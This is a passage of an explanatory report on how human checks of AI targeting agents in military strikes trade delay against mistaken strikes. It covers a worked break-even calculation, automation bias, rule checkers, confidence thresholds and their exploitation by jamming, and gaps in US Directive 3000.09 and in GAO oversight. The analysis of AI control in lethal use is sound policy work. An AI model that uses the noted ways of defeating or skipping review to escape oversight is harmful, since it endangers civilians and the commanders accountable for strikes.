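A check prevents some wrong strikes but also lets some real targets escape. A simple calculation with invented values shows how the two compare, though nobody can really measure a civilian's death against the destruction of a mortar.

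Let a correct strike be worth 20 and a mistaken one cost 100, and suppose that 10 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong. Acting on every proposal at once has an average value of

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Now add a one-minute check that catches 70 per cent of the errors and never rejects a valid target. Only 3 per cent of the proposals are now both wrong and approved, so the average value rises to

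0.9 × 20 − 0.03 × 100 = 15.

This assumes that no target escapes during the minute. If 15 per cent of the chances disappear, the value is 0.85 × 15 = 12.75, which is better than acting at once. If 60 per cent disappear, it falls to 0.4 × 15 = 6, which is worse. The two choices are equal when about 47 per cent disappear (1 − 8/15).

The break-even point moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

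| Assumption changed | Value of acting at once | Value of checking if no chances are lost | Break-even share of chances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 15 | 47% |
| The check also rejects 10% of valid targets | 8 | 13.2 | 39% |
| Each valid target that escapes costs 10 | 8 | 15 | 29% |
| The check catches only 20% of errors | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| A mistaken strike costs 150 | 3 | 13.5 | 78% |
| Only 2% of proposals are wrong | 17.6 | 19 | 7% |

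For a building, a one-minute check is worthwhile in every row, because the building will almost certainly still be there afterward. For the parked truck, whether the check is worthwhile depends on how likely the truck is to drive off in that minute. For a missile that will arrive in 50 seconds, the check would always finish too late to stop it.

Automation bias is relevant to the row in which the check catches only 20 per cent of errors. A reviewer who usually agrees with the machine takes as long as a good one but prevents fewer mistakes, so the same delay is harder to justify. Commanders might then drop the review because it is slow and rarely changes anything, instead of improving it.

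A more accurate agent also weakens the case for checking. When 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, the check is worthwhile only if it loses fewer than about 7 per cent of the chances. At 340 targets a day, though, that error rate would still mean about seven wrong targets daily.

Commanders can't legally decide by this sum alone. As Lyngaas explains, the law of armed conflict makes them responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. If a one-minute check is feasible, a commander can't skip it just because acting at once scores 8 and checking scores 6. Urgency affects what is feasible. A ship's crew with four seconds can't make a one-minute check, but a staff that chose its own deadline for striking a building has a much weaker excuse for skipping it.

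### What do other checks cost, and what do they miss?

A second source can catch errors that rereading the first would not. For the truck, this might mean waiting three minutes for another drone to film it from the side. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system watching hotel cameras missed a man in a simple disguise who left by a side exit with his head lowered. Another sensor suggested that he had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. This is one anecdote, and catching the error depended on the analyst having time to rewind.

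A second source can catch an error in the first only if it doesn't make the same error. Talbert cites accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons, and the side that was deceived lost about half its forces. A second drone would have filmed the same decoys. A sensor that detects heat or radio signals might have done better, unless the decoys gave those off too.

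A separate rule checker is much faster, taking a fraction of a second per request. It is ordinary software that blocks a request if, say, the target is within 200 metres of a protected site or the latest picture is more than ten minutes old. It checks the thousandth request as reliably as the first. It should not use the agent's own model, which might repeat the agent's mistake. But it can only check against the lists it has, so if the list of protected sites had lacked the school in Minab, the checker would have let the strike through.

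The system could also be set not to act when its confidence is low. Kreps proposes that forces agree on common confidence thresholds. A high-confidence identification could permit immediate action, a medium one would require human review, and a low one would require more information. Most of the delay would then fall on doubtful cases. She reports that NATO members currently apply different thresholds, so allies could act differently on the same information.

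Kreps's proposal depends on how well a system's confidence scores match its accuracy, and the experimental Air Force targeting system was far less accurate than its scores indicated. Its wrong answers could have led straight to action, while correct answers from a system with lower scores waited for review. An enemy can also exploit the rule by creating uncertainty, for instance by jamming a sensor until the system will not fire.

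Talbert would put delays only before irreversible decisions and let the rest of the kill chain run at machine speed. Running at machine speed does no harm while an agent searches files or moves a camera, and the same principle lets a fast model steer while a slow one is still reasoning. However, an action that looks reversible may not be. For example, the airbase's interceptors could return too late to help. A late check must also detect the error despite all the later work the agent has based on it.

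Some improvements to the reviewer's screen add only seconds to each review. Talbert suggests hiding the system's confidence score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, and requiring the reviewer to write one sentence on why the target qualifies now. If writing that sentence takes 15 seconds, 1,000 targets would require about four hours of extra work. Talbert also points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will tend to approve.

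Hiding the score fits Shaw and Nave's findings, but hiding the recommendation as well would fit them better. The major would then watch the film and write down what she sees before learning that the agent reported a mortar. Talbert admits that people can end up doing any of these steps without thinking, as a reviewer probably does after typing "meets the criteria" 300 times.

He also wants one person to find the target and another to authorise the strike. This requires more staff, which small units may not have. It helps only if the second person looks at the evidence, because otherwise each may assume the other has checked it.

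These measures all test proposals that have reached the reviewer, but Talbert is more worried about the alternatives that the software leaves out. He describes a "triage trap" in which the commander sees only one target, whereas in ordinary automation bias the commander sees several and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. A review of the strike request on the truck will reveal that the agent considered and dropped "farm vehicle with pipes" only if the system has to show its rejected explanations. Showing two or three would add perhaps half a minute of reading and give the major something specific to look for in the film.

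Officials rechecked the intelligence on the Chinese ship in time, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that a fixed procedure required them to.

### What do American rules cover?

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. As Lyngaas notes, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exceptions include some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

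Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* quotes the policy's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The clinic objects that the policy applies only to the Defense Department and not to the CIA.

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems for cyberspace operations or to unarmed drones, according to a passage reproduced by GlobalSpec. It would therefore seem to exclude the Army's planned hacking agent, ECHOTRIBBLE, and the drone that films the truck.

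The largest gap concerns decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks options. They argue that this software shapes the decision before a person sees it, and that people can't easily verify its recommendations under time pressure. This is their reply to the usual justification for the gap, which is that a person still decides.

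Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such systems. For every engagement that uses AI to find or recommend a target, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage, and the system would keep readable records of its reasoning. They also want mandatory legal reviews, more testing, stricter purchasing standards and better training.

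Review at every stage would take the most time. If it took five minutes at each of the five steps from finding a target to engaging it, 1,000 targets would require about 417 hours of work, or 17 to 18 teams working around the clock for a day. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day could probably staff those teams, but Central Command had only one person left on its civilian-harm team.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, focuses on what commanders can do before an operation. It recommends that they decide when and where their forces may use a decision-support system, that operators in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units renew their certification regularly. Each unit would also have a "Responsible AI officer" to record and report errors. None of this delays a strike, and the error records could eventually provide the failure rates that are now missing.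 But even an operator who has passed the examination can't review a target properly in 20 seconds.

Congress has discussed the gap but not closed it. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the official page for the September hearing, lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The list includes no one from the Pentagon or from a company that sells these systems. The commission is a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation, so the hearing put the concerns on record but did not lead directly to a new rule.

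### Who checks that the rules work?

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. The policy rests on six principles from a 2021 memo, including testing and continuous monitoring. The principles are guidance and are not binding as a formal instruction would be. In 2022 the department turned them into 64 tasks.

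Twenty-nine of those tasks were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By February, the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the department reported 378 uses of AI that month. The council where the department's offices solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

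GAO also surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the officials had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

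The survey covered only ten of several hundred projects, and some were at an early stage. The six that identified a risk may have been more careful than the other four. The survey didn't measure errors and doesn't show that any of the systems is unsafe. The uncertainty about monitoring is the most troubling answer, because a system that worked in testing can fail after the enemy changes its tactics or a supplier replaces the model.

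GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

### Do existing law and command responsibility suffice?

Defence Secretary Hegseth maintains that the necessary safeguards already exist. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he told senators in spring 2026. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official also said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's own definition of weapons that need no further intervention.

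There is a reasonable case for relying on command responsibility. The law of armed conflict applies whether a commander uses a map, a spreadsheet or a language model, so it doesn't go out of date when the software changes. Commanders who know they will answer for a strike have a reason to provide enough reviewers, and military lawyers can advise them on the particular case. A detailed rule for AI could require the same review for missile defence and a planned strike on a building, which would be too slow for the first and perhaps too hasty for the second.

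Even officials who defend this approach want to change the policy. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a Senate hearing on 19 May at which Republican senator Joni Ernst said the directive was not designed for the current pace of AI targeting. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating". His examples were autonomous mine-hunting and a space-based interceptor that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile. An update along those lines might permit more autonomy and might not cover decision support.

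The department's recent instructions also make refusal harder in at least one area. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memo on approving counter-drone equipment. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules for operational use, and needless paperwork can get people killed when drones are attacking. But the same approach to strikes would make refusing a target harder than approving it, which is the opposite of what Talbert recommends.

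Command responsibility also works mainly after the event. A commander can be punished for a careless strike, and that prospect may make the next commander more careful, but it doesn't give the major by the bridge more time or a second picture. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an investigation of the Minab strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. The answer could help commanders decide how much to check the next target, but the Pentagon has not published it.
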